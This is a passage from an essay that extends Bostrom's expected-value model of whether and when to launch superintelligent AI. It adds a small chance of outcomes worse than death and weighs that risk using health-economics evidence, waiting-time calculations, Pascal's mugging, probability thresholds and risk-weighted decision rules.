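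Later research has found similar concerns. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* reports that when people were asked to describe a health state so bad that they would choose immediate death, most descriptions were of vegetative states or severe brain damage. In a study that SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) discusses, 29 older adults with serious illnesses most often mentioned burdening loved ones and losing human connection. Someone who cares only about their own welfare would count the distress of feeling like a burden, but not the burden on others. Clinicians may think first of pain. Nearly all participants in *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* considered unrelievable suffering worse than death.

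In the survey most often cited on this subject, the physician Emily Rubin and her colleagues interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016. The patients were aged 60 or over and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease. CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, Rubin's account for a behavioral economics center at the university, describes a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% of patients rated incontinence of bowel and bladder as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% of needing care around the clock. It also reports that more than 70% thought life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

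The percentages combine "worse than death" with "neither better nor worse", so they overstate how many patients rated these conditions worse than death. All the patients came from one health system and judged one problem at a time, with no mention of how good the rest of life would be. Many people live with incontinence or round-the-clock care and value their lives. According to Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016), Rubin's team warned that patients may underestimate how well they could adapt.

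Averages also hide large differences between people. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to ten years in any condition they were offered, including the worst on the three-level questionnaire. Fourteen of those 18 could not think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die than live with it for ten years. For these people, an outcome of the AI gamble might have to be much worse than any illness to count as worse than death.

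People's judgments of a condition also depend on the circumstances they imagine. *Does context matter?* compared judgments of EQ-5D conditions with and without a description of a patient who has three months to live and limited support. With the description, the share of conditions that ranked below death rose from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK, from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland. The short life expectancy may explain part of the increase, but survivors of a takeover might also have limited support, so it is risky to apply values from patients in good hospitals to them.

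### Conditions people live with

In *People in states worse than dead* (2018), Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues looked at how people with scores below zero felt about their lives. They sent questionnaires to 10,000 people aged 65 or over in two Swedish municipalities and received 6,611 usable replies. The older UK value set placed 115 respondents, just under 2%, in a state worse than death.

About 45% of the 115 described themselves as happy or fairly happy. Forty-six percent said their life was at least quite satisfactory, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied. As a group they were worse off than the others, so the low scores did reflect hardship. But the researchers concluded that most of them probably wouldn't judge their own state to be worse than death. A negative EQ-5D score is a prediction based on other people's preferences, not the person's own view of whether life is worth living.

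The questionnaire didn't ask respondents directly whether they would rather be dead, and an unhappy person may still very much want to live. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, uses the term "neutral point" for the point on a well-being scale that is equivalent to non-existence, and describes the evidence about it as critically scarce. Someone who rates their satisfaction at 2 out of 10 might be above or below it.

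Locked-in syndrome is a more striking example. It leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs, and many can communicate only with their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and Ledoux (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association, and 91 replied. The main results cover 65 of them. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72% of the 65 said they were happy, and 7% expressed a wish for euthanasia. Yet 58% said they would not want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. Evidently, a person can be happy now without wanting every possible extension of life, perhaps because they fear coming back in a worse condition.

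The patients who replied were probably not typical. They belonged to an association, and AFP's *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) reports that two-thirds had a partner and lived at home. Locked-in patients also need help to fill in a questionnaire, and may hesitate to complain in front of their carer. Even so, other studies have had similar results. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, notes that patients' quality of life tends to be better than carers and relatives assume.

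Much of the gap comes from *adaptation*. Someone who imagines becoming paralyzed thinks of everything they would lose, and perhaps of the first terrible weeks. Someone who has been paralyzed for years has found other things to enjoy, changed some of their goals and stopped comparing every day with the past. In the French survey, patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. In another study of 39 patients, nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life after six years, and the severity of their disability at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. (Only those who survived all six years could answer the second time.)

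Health economists disagree about whether to use imagined or lived judgments. Some favor the public's judgments because taxpayers fund health care and should decide what it aims for, while others favor patients' judgments because only people who have been in a condition know what it is like. A self-interested person weighing the AI gamble doesn't have to consider taxpayers, so lived judgments seem the better guide. But adaptation changes what people want as well as how they feel. The contented man in the enclosure has adapted completely, and anyone who would reject his judgment of his own life has to ask how other adapted judgments came about before accepting them. Most people would trust the judgment of a locked-in patient who has found new interests and keeps old friends, but it is harder to decide whether to trust that of a prisoner who has merely stopped expecting anything better.

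This evidence suggests that many survivors whom an AI neglected or confined would probably cope better than they now expect, as long as they had company, something to do and some relief from pain. Someone who imagined being miserable in a shelter, and so guessed that 5% of survivors would have lives worse than death, might reasonably lower that guess.

### Suffering outside the range of the evidence

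Adaptation is much less reassuring if someone wants the suffering to continue. A patient can learn what makes an illness easier to bear, but a cruel ruler, or an AI carrying out a threat, could notice that a captive was coping and change the conditions. With enough control over the captive's brain, the AI might be able to prevent adaptation altogether. The happy locked-in patients also had families and medical care, which a captive might not have.

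The length of the suffering is a separate difficulty, because time trade-offs usually concern about ten years, and extending them to 1,400 assumes that each year is as bad as the last. That may be false even for ordinary illness. Sutherland and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward Quality of Survival* (1982), found that people could consider a poor state of health better than death for a short time but worse than death for a longer one. They called the limit the "maximal endurable time". Later years might also be less bad than the first, if the person grew used to them. Nobody has lived for centuries, so nobody can report which effect would be stronger over that time. The good outcome is just as unfamiliar, so people have to imagine both sides of the severity ratio.

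The interviews also deal poorly with suffering that can't be escaped. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) describes a survey that asked the blog's readers to choose between a painless death now and a lifetime of working as a cashier for 16 hours a day, seven days a week. One reader chose the job because he thought he could leave it and die whenever he wanted, although the question didn't offer that option. People may likewise assume a way out when they judge an illness, and so underestimate how bad the illness would be without one.

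Another question in the same survey, closer to the stakes of the AI gamble, asked how certain people would have to be of going to heaven before they preferred a world with both heaven and hell to one where death ends in oblivion. This is a standard gamble with endless happiness as the good state and endless suffering as the bad one. The 1,090 respondents were asked to consider only their own interests. Of these, 320 (about 29%) required certainty of heaven, so they have no finite k. Another 69 would have accepted certain damnation, which, if they were serious, would mean that they considered hell no worse than oblivion. The rest gave answers across the full range in between.

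The respondents were readers who chose to answer an online survey, and the question left heaven and hell undefined. One commented that he would need only about a 60/40 split for some of the milder depictions of hell, which implies a k of 1.5, but practically 100% for the worst, which implies an enormous k. Answers to different questions about suffering and oblivion were also only weakly correlated, so people don't seem to have a single stable attitude that would yield a k for every situation.

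When online workers judged whole populations instead of their own prospects, they wanted at least 72% of people to enjoy the greatest bliss imaginable to outweigh the worst imaginable suffering of the rest. Becoming a random member of that population would be a standard gamble with q = 0.72, which gives a k of about 2.6. But people may accept different risks for strangers than for themselves.

A person can still put the standard gamble to themselves, with a successful launch as the good state and a specific bad takeover outcome as the bad state. Their answer will probably change with the details and their mood. Even if it varies only between 90% and 97%, k varies between 9 and about 32.

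## Calculating what a small probability does to the comparison

Bostrom's go/no-go model compares 1,400 years of life after a successful launch with 40 years without one. A person can extend the model by adding a probability for the terrible outcome and a severity ratio, k, though Bostrom doesn't do this himself. The calculations below are illustrations that use assumed inputs as well as his.

### Adding a terrible outcome to the formula

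Suppose a launch has three possible results. With probability d the person dies at once. With probability w they survive in the terrible outcome. Otherwise they get the good outcome, an average of 1,400 good years. If the terrible outcome lasts equally long, it is worth −k × 1,400. Launching then beats ordinary mortality if

(1 − d − w) × 1,400 − w × k × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 and rearranging gives

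d + (1 + k) × w < 1 − 40/1,400

The right-hand side is about 0.971, the same 97% ceiling as before. If w is zero, the formula is Bostrom's own.

A percentage point of w therefore counts as much as 1 + k percentage points of d. The 1 accounts for the loss of the good outcome, which death also causes, and the k accounts for the terrible outcome being worse than death. If k is 100, one point of w is as bad as 101 points of d. We can call the left-hand side the *effective risk*, meaning the risk of death that would be as bad as both dangers together. It can be more than 100%, because a gamble can be worse than certain death.

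The table gives the largest w a person could tolerate if d is 20%. The last column applies the 3% yearly discount, which lowers the limit on the effective risk from 97.1% to 44.2%.

| Severity ratio k | Largest tolerable w, no discount | Largest tolerable w, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than death) | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 38.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.76% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.077% | 0.024% |

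At a k of 1, hardly anyone's estimate of w would be high enough to change the answer. At a k of 100, the limits on w fall inside the range of 0.01% to 2% that is hard to rule out for one person. With the earlier illustrative w of 0.3%, the effective risk is 20% + 101 × 0.3%, or 50.3%. That is well below 97.1%, so a person who doesn't discount should still prefer the gamble, but it is above 44.2%, so a person who discounts at 3% should not. At the same w, the answer changes at a k of about 256 for the first person and about 80 for the second.

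The largest tolerable w depends less on the chance of death, d, than on k. Without a discount and with k at 100, raising d from 20% to 50% lowers the largest tolerable w from 0.76% to 0.47%. Raising k from 10 to 100 cuts it to about a ninth.

Anyone who has answered the standard gamble doesn't need to estimate k separately. If q is the chance of the good outcome at which they were indifferent, then 1 + k equals 1 / (1 − q). With d at 20% and no discount, the largest w they could accept is 0.771 × (1 − q), which is 7.7% for someone who answered 90% and 2.3% for someone who answered 97%. Someone who would insist on certainty in the standard gamble should refuse the AI gamble at any w above zero.

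Bostrom's later models make the value of x years proportional to x raised to a power, so that each extra year adds less. His middle setting for the power is 0.74, based on research in health economics. On that scale, 40 years are worth 7.2% of 1,400 years instead of 2.9%. With d at 20% and k at 100, the largest tolerable w falls slightly, from 0.76% to 0.72%. If the person also discounts at 3%, it falls from 0.24% to 0.15%. The power formula doesn't work for a negative number of years, so it can't be used to value the terrible outcome. A k from the standard gamble already includes the person's caution about risk, so adjusting it again would count that caution twice.

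### How long the suffering lasts

The formula assumes that the terrible outcome lasts as long as the good one. Many of the terrible outcomes people imagine would be much shorter, which makes an enormous difference to someone who doesn't discount. The next table shows how the result changes with the average length of the terrible outcome, if each year of it is ten times as bad as a good year is good and d stays at 20%.

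| Average length | k, no discount | Largest tolerable w | k, 3% discount | Largest tolerable w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.07 | 72% | 2.4 | 7.2% |
| 40 years | 0.29 | 60% | 5.6 | 3.7% |
| 1,400 years | 10 | 7.0% | 10 | 2.2% |

Without a discount, ten years of severe suffering are hardly worse than death. They cancel out 100 good years, but a person who dies already loses 1,400. A mild outcome also has little effect, even if it lasts. If it lasts 1,400 years and each year is a tenth as bad as a good year is good, k is 0.1 and the largest tolerable w is 70%.

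Many people would find the first row hard to accept. They may feel that ten years of such suffering should weigh far more against a gain of centuries, and a person who feels this way cares less about the distant future than the undiscounted sum assumes. The suffering would start soon after the launch, while most of the 1,400 good years would come much later, so discounting makes a short ordeal weigh more against the long life. It also makes the gamble look worse by bringing the value of an ordinary life closer to that of a very long one.

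A better life after the launch barely moves Bostrom's ceiling on the risk of death, but it greatly raises the largest tolerable w, because k measures the terrible outcome against the good one. If the good outcome becomes ten times better and the terrible one stays the same, a k of 100 falls to 10, and the largest tolerable w rises from 0.76% to 7.2%. Someone who expects bliss can therefore accept more risk of misery, provided the same technology doesn't also make the misery ten times worse. But someone who imagines minds capable of far greater happiness has little reason to assume that the capacity for suffering would stay the same.

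### Suffering in an ordinary life

The formula has so far left out the suffering in the 40 years of ordinary mortality. Suppose, as before, that one person in ten spends the last year of life in a condition worse than death, and, to favor the gamble as much as possible, that this year is as bad as a year of the terrible outcome with k at 100. That person loses one good year, and the suffering cancels out the value of another 100. Averaged over everyone, the loss is 0.1 × 101, or 10.1 good years, so an ordinary life is worth 29.9 good years instead of 40.

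The largest tolerable w rises from 0.764% to 0.771%. Even leaving the 40 years out of the sum would raise it only to 0.79%, because 40 years is such a small part of 1,400.

The gamble can add to the expected amount of suffering even while making a terrible condition much less likely, because a year at the end of life is so much shorter than 1,400 years. This result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that a successful launch could reduce a person's chance of ever being in such a condition from 10% to about 1%.

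For someone who discounts at 3%, ordinary suffering strengthens the case for the gamble more, raising the largest tolerable w from 0.24% to 0.38% on the same assumptions. If the year is only ten times as bad as a good year is good, which seems closer to how most patients describe hard conditions, the limit rises to just 0.25%.

### How long to wait for safer AI

The choice so far has been between launching AI now and never launching it. A third option is to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting makes the launch less risky, but the person may die before it happens.

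Bostrom's basic model of waiting treats the yearly risk of dying as constant. It is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch goes wrong starts at p₀ and shrinks by the same fraction every year. If it shrinks by a fraction g, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly improvement gives an r of about 0.105. The expected number of years for someone who waits until time t is

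E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow.

E(t) is greatest when the risk of the launch has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With a 10% yearly improvement, this is 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But the person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying before they could benefit, and 2.5% of an 81.4% chance of success is about two percentage points as well. Beyond that point waiting costs more than it gains. The time needed to reach it is

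t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the calculated wait is negative, the person should launch at once. For a starting risk of 20%, the wait is 0.67 years, which matches the 8.1 months in Bostrom's table. Waiting that long raises expected life only slightly, from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader who programmed the model found a mistake in one entry of the table. For a 95% starting risk and a 1% yearly improvement, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3. The formula also gives 31.4, and the mistake doesn't affect the figures here.

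### How a terrible outcome lengthens the wait

If d and w both fall by 10% a year, the extended model needs only one change, which is to put the effective risk in place of p₀. Let d be 20%, w be 0.5% and k be 100. The effective risk is 0.2 + 101 × 0.005, or 0.705, and the best wait is

(1/0.105) × ln(0.705 × 5.37) ≈ 12.6 years

So a chance of one in 200 lengthens the wait from eight months to more than twelve years. The benefit of waiting is also no longer tiny. Launching at once is worth 413 good years, while launching after 12.6 years is worth 842, even though the person in the model has a 27% chance of dying during the wait.

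| Severity ratio k | Best wait if w is 0.1% | Best wait if w is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 1,000 | 17.7 years | 31.6 years |

In the last row, an immediate launch would be worse than never launching. Waiting turns a gamble the person should refuse into one worth taking, but only if safety keeps improving by 10% a year for decades. Bostrom doubts it would, because he expects a burst of progress once researchers have the actual system to study, followed by diminishing returns.

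A burst like that would make long waits unnecessary. If both risks fell by 90% a year, the best wait would be 1.3 years if no terrible outcome were possible, and 1.8 years with a w of 0.5% and a k of 100. Bostrom's advice to develop the capability quickly and then pause would then need only a somewhat longer pause.

Safety research might lower d but not w. Technical work that stops an AI from killing people, for example, may do nothing about a cruel owner. With w fixed at 0.5% and k at 100, the best wait is about 7.6 years. That is shorter than 12.6 years because each year of waiting brings a smaller improvement. It is still much longer than eight months because the fixed danger halves the value of the launch, so a person loses less by dying before it.

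With a 3% discount, the best wait lengthens to 2.6 years if w is zero, and to 14.6 years if w starts at 0.5% and falls along with d. If w stays at 0.5%, launching at any date is no better than never launching, because the fixed part of the effective risk, 50.5%, alone exceeds the limit of 44.2%.

Someone unsure about w can compare how many years they would lose by each of two mistakes. Suppose w is zero, but the person waits 12.6 years because they think it is 0.5%. Without a discount, they lose about 143 of the 1,121 years they could have expected. Suppose instead that w is 0.5%, but they launch after eight months because they think it is zero. They then lose about 368 of the 842 years they could have expected. A person who considered the two values equally likely should act on their average, 0.25%, and wait 8.4 years. The average can be much higher than the most likely value. Someone who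 was 90% sure that w was 0.01%, but thought it might otherwise be 2%, would have an average of 0.21%, about twenty times the value they thought most likely.

Testing may not show whether w is zero or only small. In one of Bostrom's models, developers run safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. Such tests soon expose a system with an 80% risk. But a system with a w of 0.5% would fail even a test aimed only at the terrible outcome once in 200 attempts, on average. A person who initially thought zero and 0.5% equally likely would need about 440 passes in a row to become 90% confident in zero. Researchers who understood how a terrible outcome would arise could probably design more revealing tests.

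### When safety work makes the terrible outcome likelier

So far w has fallen or stayed the same, but it could also rise, because the danger of a near miss is greatest when alignment is only partly solved. Partial progress on alignment could turn some futures in which everyone dies into futures in which people survive in misery.

Suppose safety work removes one percentage point from d, and a share s of that point goes to w while the rest goes to success. The effective risk changes by −1 + s × (1 + k) percentage points, so the work improves the gamble only if s is less than 1 / (1 + k). If k is 100, the work makes the gamble worse when more than about one in a hundred of the deaths it prevents become terrible outcomes. If k is 10, the limit is one in eleven.

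If s is above the limit, each year of research makes the gamble worse, so a person should either launch now or wait until alignment is nearly complete. The next table uses invented figures for a w that rises and then falls. Again, k is 100, d falls by 10% a year and nothing is discounted.

| Launch date | d | w | Expected value in good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 979 |
| In 10 years | 7.0% | 1% | −78 |
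| In 30 years | 0.8% | 0.01% | 670 |
| Never | n/a | n/a | 40 |

Launching after ten years is the worst choice, although its risk of death is about a third of today's. Launching now is the best, but that depends on the first row's w of 0.1%. If today's w were 0.4%, an immediate launch would be worth 554, and waiting 30 years would be better. Nobody knows today's w well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.4%, so the table gives no reason to hurry. The kind of safety work a delay would allow also matters, because lowering w from 0.5% to 0.4% would be worth as much as taking ten percentage points off d.

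The people in charge of a pause could also raise w. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. An exemption for national security could move AI into military hands and make a coup easier, and a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarian rule. His model treats such effects as secondary drawbacks, but here they would directly raise w, because they make it more likely that a few people will gain permanent control over everyone else.

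A very small rise in w could cancel the benefit of waiting. In the first year of waiting, d falls from 20% to 18%. With k at 100, a rise in w of 0.02 percentage points would undo that. If 90% of people would survive such a regime and 5% of the survivors would have lives worse than death, as in the earlier illustration, an increase of only about 0.44 percentage points in the risk of capture would raise w by that much. Racing ahead could also put AI in the wrong hands, and a pause that gave legislatures time to limit the owners' power might lower w by just as much.

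### Age and illness

According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The first group has fewer good years to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. The table shows how far this holds once a terrible outcome is possible. It keeps the starting value of d at 20% and k at 100. In the third column, w starts at 0.5% and falls by 10% a year along with d. The waits are undiscounted.

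| Years left without AI | Best wait if w is zero | Best wait if w is 0.5% | Largest tolerable w for launching now, no discount | The same, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | None | 0.79% | 0.73% |
| 10 | None | 3.6 years | 0.79% | 0.56% |
| 40 | 8 months | 12.6 years | 0.76% | 0.24% |
| 60 | 4.0 years | 16.0 years | 0.75% | 0.14% |

Under the simple model, a person with two years left could accept a 99.9% risk of death. But being close to death does little to make the terrible outcome more acceptable, so the limit on w in the fourth column is almost the same for everyone. A dying patient loses much less from an early death than a healthy young adult does, but centuries of misery would be equally bad for both. If k were 1,000 and w were 0.5%, all four people should refuse an immediate launch.

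With discounting, the tolerable w again depends on age. Someone with ten years left could tolerate a w about four times as high as someone with 60 years left. The older person has less ordinary life to lose, and discounting makes that difference larger relative to the value of the long life.

The waiting times for healthy people are probably too short. Whether to wait another year depends on the risk of dying in that year, which the model sets at 2.5% for the average person by assuming 40 remaining years at a constant risk. Real mortality is low for decades and then climbs. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With a yearly risk of 0.8% in his formula, the best wait for d at 20% and w at zero is almost 11 years instead of eight months. With w at 0.5% and k at 100, it is almost 23 years. These figures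 are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, much of the case for an early launch on behalf of an average person comes from the assumption of constant mortality. A healthy 35-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk well below 0.8% and could wait even longer.

For the seriously ill, the assumption is less misleading because their risk really is high now. Their quality of life also affects the calculation, and outsiders often judge it badly. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people who would make decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. A healthy person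 who thinks an old or sick patient has nothing to lose from a gamble on AI may therefore be wrong.

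## When the expected-value answer should not be trusted

The extended formula puts no limit on k. With a 20% risk of death and no discount, a person should refuse the AI gamble whenever (1 + k) × w is more than 77.1%. Any w above zero therefore leads to refusal if k is large enough. If w is one in a billion, a k of about 770 million is enough.

Nobody could measure such a k with a standard gamble, but it is easy to invent a scenario that produces one. If a computer ran a copy of someone a million times faster than a brain, 1,400 years would seem like 1.4 billion years to the copy. Even if each of those years were as bad as a good year is good, k would be a million. If each were a thousand times as bad, k would be a billion.

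### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by Bostrom based on a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, illustrates a problem with expected-value calculations. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that he would. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres, but Pascal finds this promise harder to believe because he doubts the man has that much money.

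The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. Pascal would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

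He does so because he counts every happy day equally, however many there are, and rejects both risk aversion and discounting. He would respond to a threat the same way he responds to a promise. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to cover bad outcomes as well as good ones, so that for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is worse.

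In an online discussion of fates worse than death, one participant accepted this kind of reasoning, arguing that people caught in such a fate would do anything to escape it, so everyone should do anything to prevent it. The participant thought the extreme badness made up for the very low probability, and acknowledged that this led to Pascal's mugging. A critic replied that people can strongly prefer one outcome to another without being willing to do anything for it, and that someone in an extreme situation may react irrationally. The critic was also puzzled by the mention of Pascal's mugging, which people usually count against an argument. The participant answered that ignoring what one's future self would want is a kind of self-betrayal.

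The appeal to a future self has some force, but a person has many possible future selves. One of them may be dying at 70 of a disease that superintelligence could have cured, and might desperately wish they had taken the gamble. Someone choosing today can't satisfy all of them, so they still have to consider how likely each future is as well as how bad.

The risks in the main comparison are also far larger than the mugger's. A w of 0.3% is 30 trillion times the probability of his magic, and even 0.01%, the bottom of the range that is hard to rule out, is the kind of risk that people buy insurance against. A person who refuses the gamble because w is 0.3% and k is 300 may have the numbers wrong, but is not falling for a Pascal's mugging. An argument becomes one when w is a guess about something nobody has any evidence for and k is in the millions.

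At that point, whether the answer favors taking or refusing the AI gamble is unreliable too. Refusing still leaves some bizarre risks, since a later regime might build the same machines in secret. If k is a billion, the answer depends on whether the chance of that is a few billionths higher or lower than the chance after a launch now, and nobody knows. Some philosophers answer Pascal's mugger similarly, by arguing that if Pascal keeps his wallet, he might have an equally tiny chance of an equally enormous reward from somebody else.

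In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This is good advice for the AI gamble. If someone calculates an expected value of minus a billion good years from a probability they guessed in a minute, the result mostly reflects the guess. Allowing for error doesn't settle what to do about a tiny probability that a person actually believes, but there are several proposals for that.

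### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest proposal is to treat any outcome whose probability is below some threshold as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) report in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the philosopher Bradley Monton defended this view in 2019 and named it after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had suggested it in a 1714 letter. Pascal could then refuse the mugger who promises him an enormous but very improbable reward for his wallet.

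Ignoring unlikely outcomes is a problem because an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a person ignores everything less likely than one in 10,000, and their w of 0.3% is made up of 40 scenarios with different rulers, AIs and motives. Each has a probability of 0.0075%, so the person may ignore all of them, although their combined probability is 30 times the threshold.

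Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The person sets aside the worst outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and does the same with the best ones, instead of ignoring outcomes individually. The outcomes set aside serve only to break ties. The result no longer depends on the number of scenarios. With a threshold of 0.01%, a w of 0.3% shrinks only to 0.29%.

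Any threshold still has drawbacks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent to whether a small risk gets much smaller, or whether the bad outcome gets much worse at the same risk. If w were 0.009%, a person with a threshold of 0.01% would see no reason to reduce it a thousandfold, or to care whether the ordeal would last one year or a million.

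Small risks also add up. A yearly risk of 0.009% comes to about 0.27% over 30 years, so someone who ignored it every year would ignore a risk they would take seriously if they considered all 30 years together. In some cases, someone who ignores small probabilities can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. Ignoring small probabilities might still be sensible when dealing with a mugger who claims to have magical powers. But it helps little with a w between 0.01% and 2%, unless the threshold is so high that the person also ignores risks that most people insure against.

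### A limit on how bad an outcome can be

Limiting k is another way to stop tiny probabilities from determining the answer. If k could not exceed 1,000, a person facing a 20% risk of death could disregard any w below 0.077% without a separate rule about small probabilities.

A self-interested person has some reasons to expect a limit on how bad a fate can count as being. A brain can probably feel only so much pain at once, at least if no AI alters it. Discounting also limits how much duration can matter. At 3% a year, even an endless ordeal counts as only about 33 years, hardly more than a 1,400-year ordeal does. But the person would suffer just as much in the five-hundredth year as in the first, so this limit comes from how much they now care about the distant future.

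Beckstead and Thomas think the total value of extra years of happy life might plausibly be limited, though they are sceptical. They are especially sceptical that the total badness of extra years of a bad life is limited, because the additional years don't seem to get any less bad.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be also encourages strange risks. Suppose 1,400 years of misery are already 99% as bad as anything can be. A person facing a 1% chance of that fate should then prefer a 0.985% chance of a billion years of the same misery, because the probability is 1.5% lower in relative terms and the outcome is only about 1% worse on this scale. The limit also implies that someone who has already suffered for centuries has almost nothing left to lose from centuries more, which seems wrong.

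A limit only on how good life can be would make the gamble less attractive. If life after a successful launch could never be worth more than 200 years of life as it is now, but misery had no limit, the good outcome would be worth less and every k would rise, much as with discounting.

### Suffering that nothing outweighs

Some people instead hold that no gain could make up for extreme suffering. Philosophers call such views *lexical* because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A person with a lexical view first compares options by how much extreme suffering they risk, and considers everything else only if that is equal. About 29% of the Slate Star Codex readers who compared heaven and hell with oblivion required heaven to be certain, so this kind of answer is not rare.

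A lexical view conflicts with the *continuity axiom*, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. If a person prefers a good outcome to death and death to a terrible outcome, the axiom requires them to accept a gamble between the good and terrible outcomes in place of death if the terrible one is unlikely enough. On a lexical view, they should refuse the gamble if the terrible outcome has any probability above zero.

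People rely on something like this axiom every day. Francis, in a *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, observes that a person could be killed by a car on the way to the shops, yet it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. The same walk carries a small chance of an agonizing injury, so someone who literally meant that no gain outweighs extreme suffering could not take it for an ice cream, unless staying at home were at least as dangerous.

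A defender can reply that "extreme suffering" means only something like centuries of inescapable torment, which no traffic accident could cause. The view would then permit the walk to the shops, but it would need a sharp line between extreme and lesser suffering. An ordeal just beyond that line would be worse than any amount of suffering just short of it, although the two would feel almost the same.

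Where we draw the line for extreme suffering can even reverse the advice about AI. In the earlier illustration, a person had a 10% chance of a terrible condition in an ordinary life and a 1.1% chance if they took the gamble. If they want above all to avoid ever experiencing extreme suffering, they should take the gamble if a terrible last year of life counts, but refuse it if only centuries of torment count, because an ordinary life can't last that long.

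The lexical view remains attractive because it reflects how bad such suffering would be. A very high but finite k does too, and a person with a k of 10,000 can still justify going out for an ice cream if the chance of disaster is small enough.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argued that a reasonable person may give a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Her decision rule separates how bad an outcome is from how cautious the person is. Beckstead and Thomas regard it as the best-defended alternative to expected utility theory's account of risk aversion.

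Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, while a certain improvement still counts in full.

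As an illustration, let the terrible outcome be worth −k, death 0 and the good outcome 1, with a 20% chance of death and a 1% chance of the terrible outcome. The calculation starts at −k. The person has a 99% chance of doing at least as well as death, which is an improvement of k, so the next step adds 0.99² × k, or 0.9801k. The chance of the good outcome is 79%, which adds another 0.79², or 0.6241. The total is

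0.6241 − 0.0199k

Forty ordinary years are worth 40/1,400, or about 0.0286, if the person treats them as certain. With squaring, they should therefore refuse the gamble if k is more than about 30. Under expected value, the gamble is worth 0.79 − 0.01k, so the limit is about 76. If w is 0.3% instead of 1%, squaring lowers the limit from about 256 to about 101.

Much of that change disappears if the person got k from a standard gamble, because that k already includes their caution. Under the squared rule, someone who is indifferent at a 90% chance of the good state has a k of 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, rather than the 9 they would have under expected value. With w at 1%, a person following expected value should refuse the AI gamble if they would have asked for more than a 98.7% chance of the good state in the standard gamble. Under the squared rule the threshold is 98.4%, so the two rules give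 different answers only for people who fall between those two figures.

Under Buchak's rule, a tiny probability of a terrible outcome can still decide the answer. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a very unlikely terrible outcome and doesn't limit its influence. If w is one in a million, the person should refuse if k is above about 306,000 under Buchak's rule, compared with 771,000 under expected value.

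### Why every rule has an awkward result

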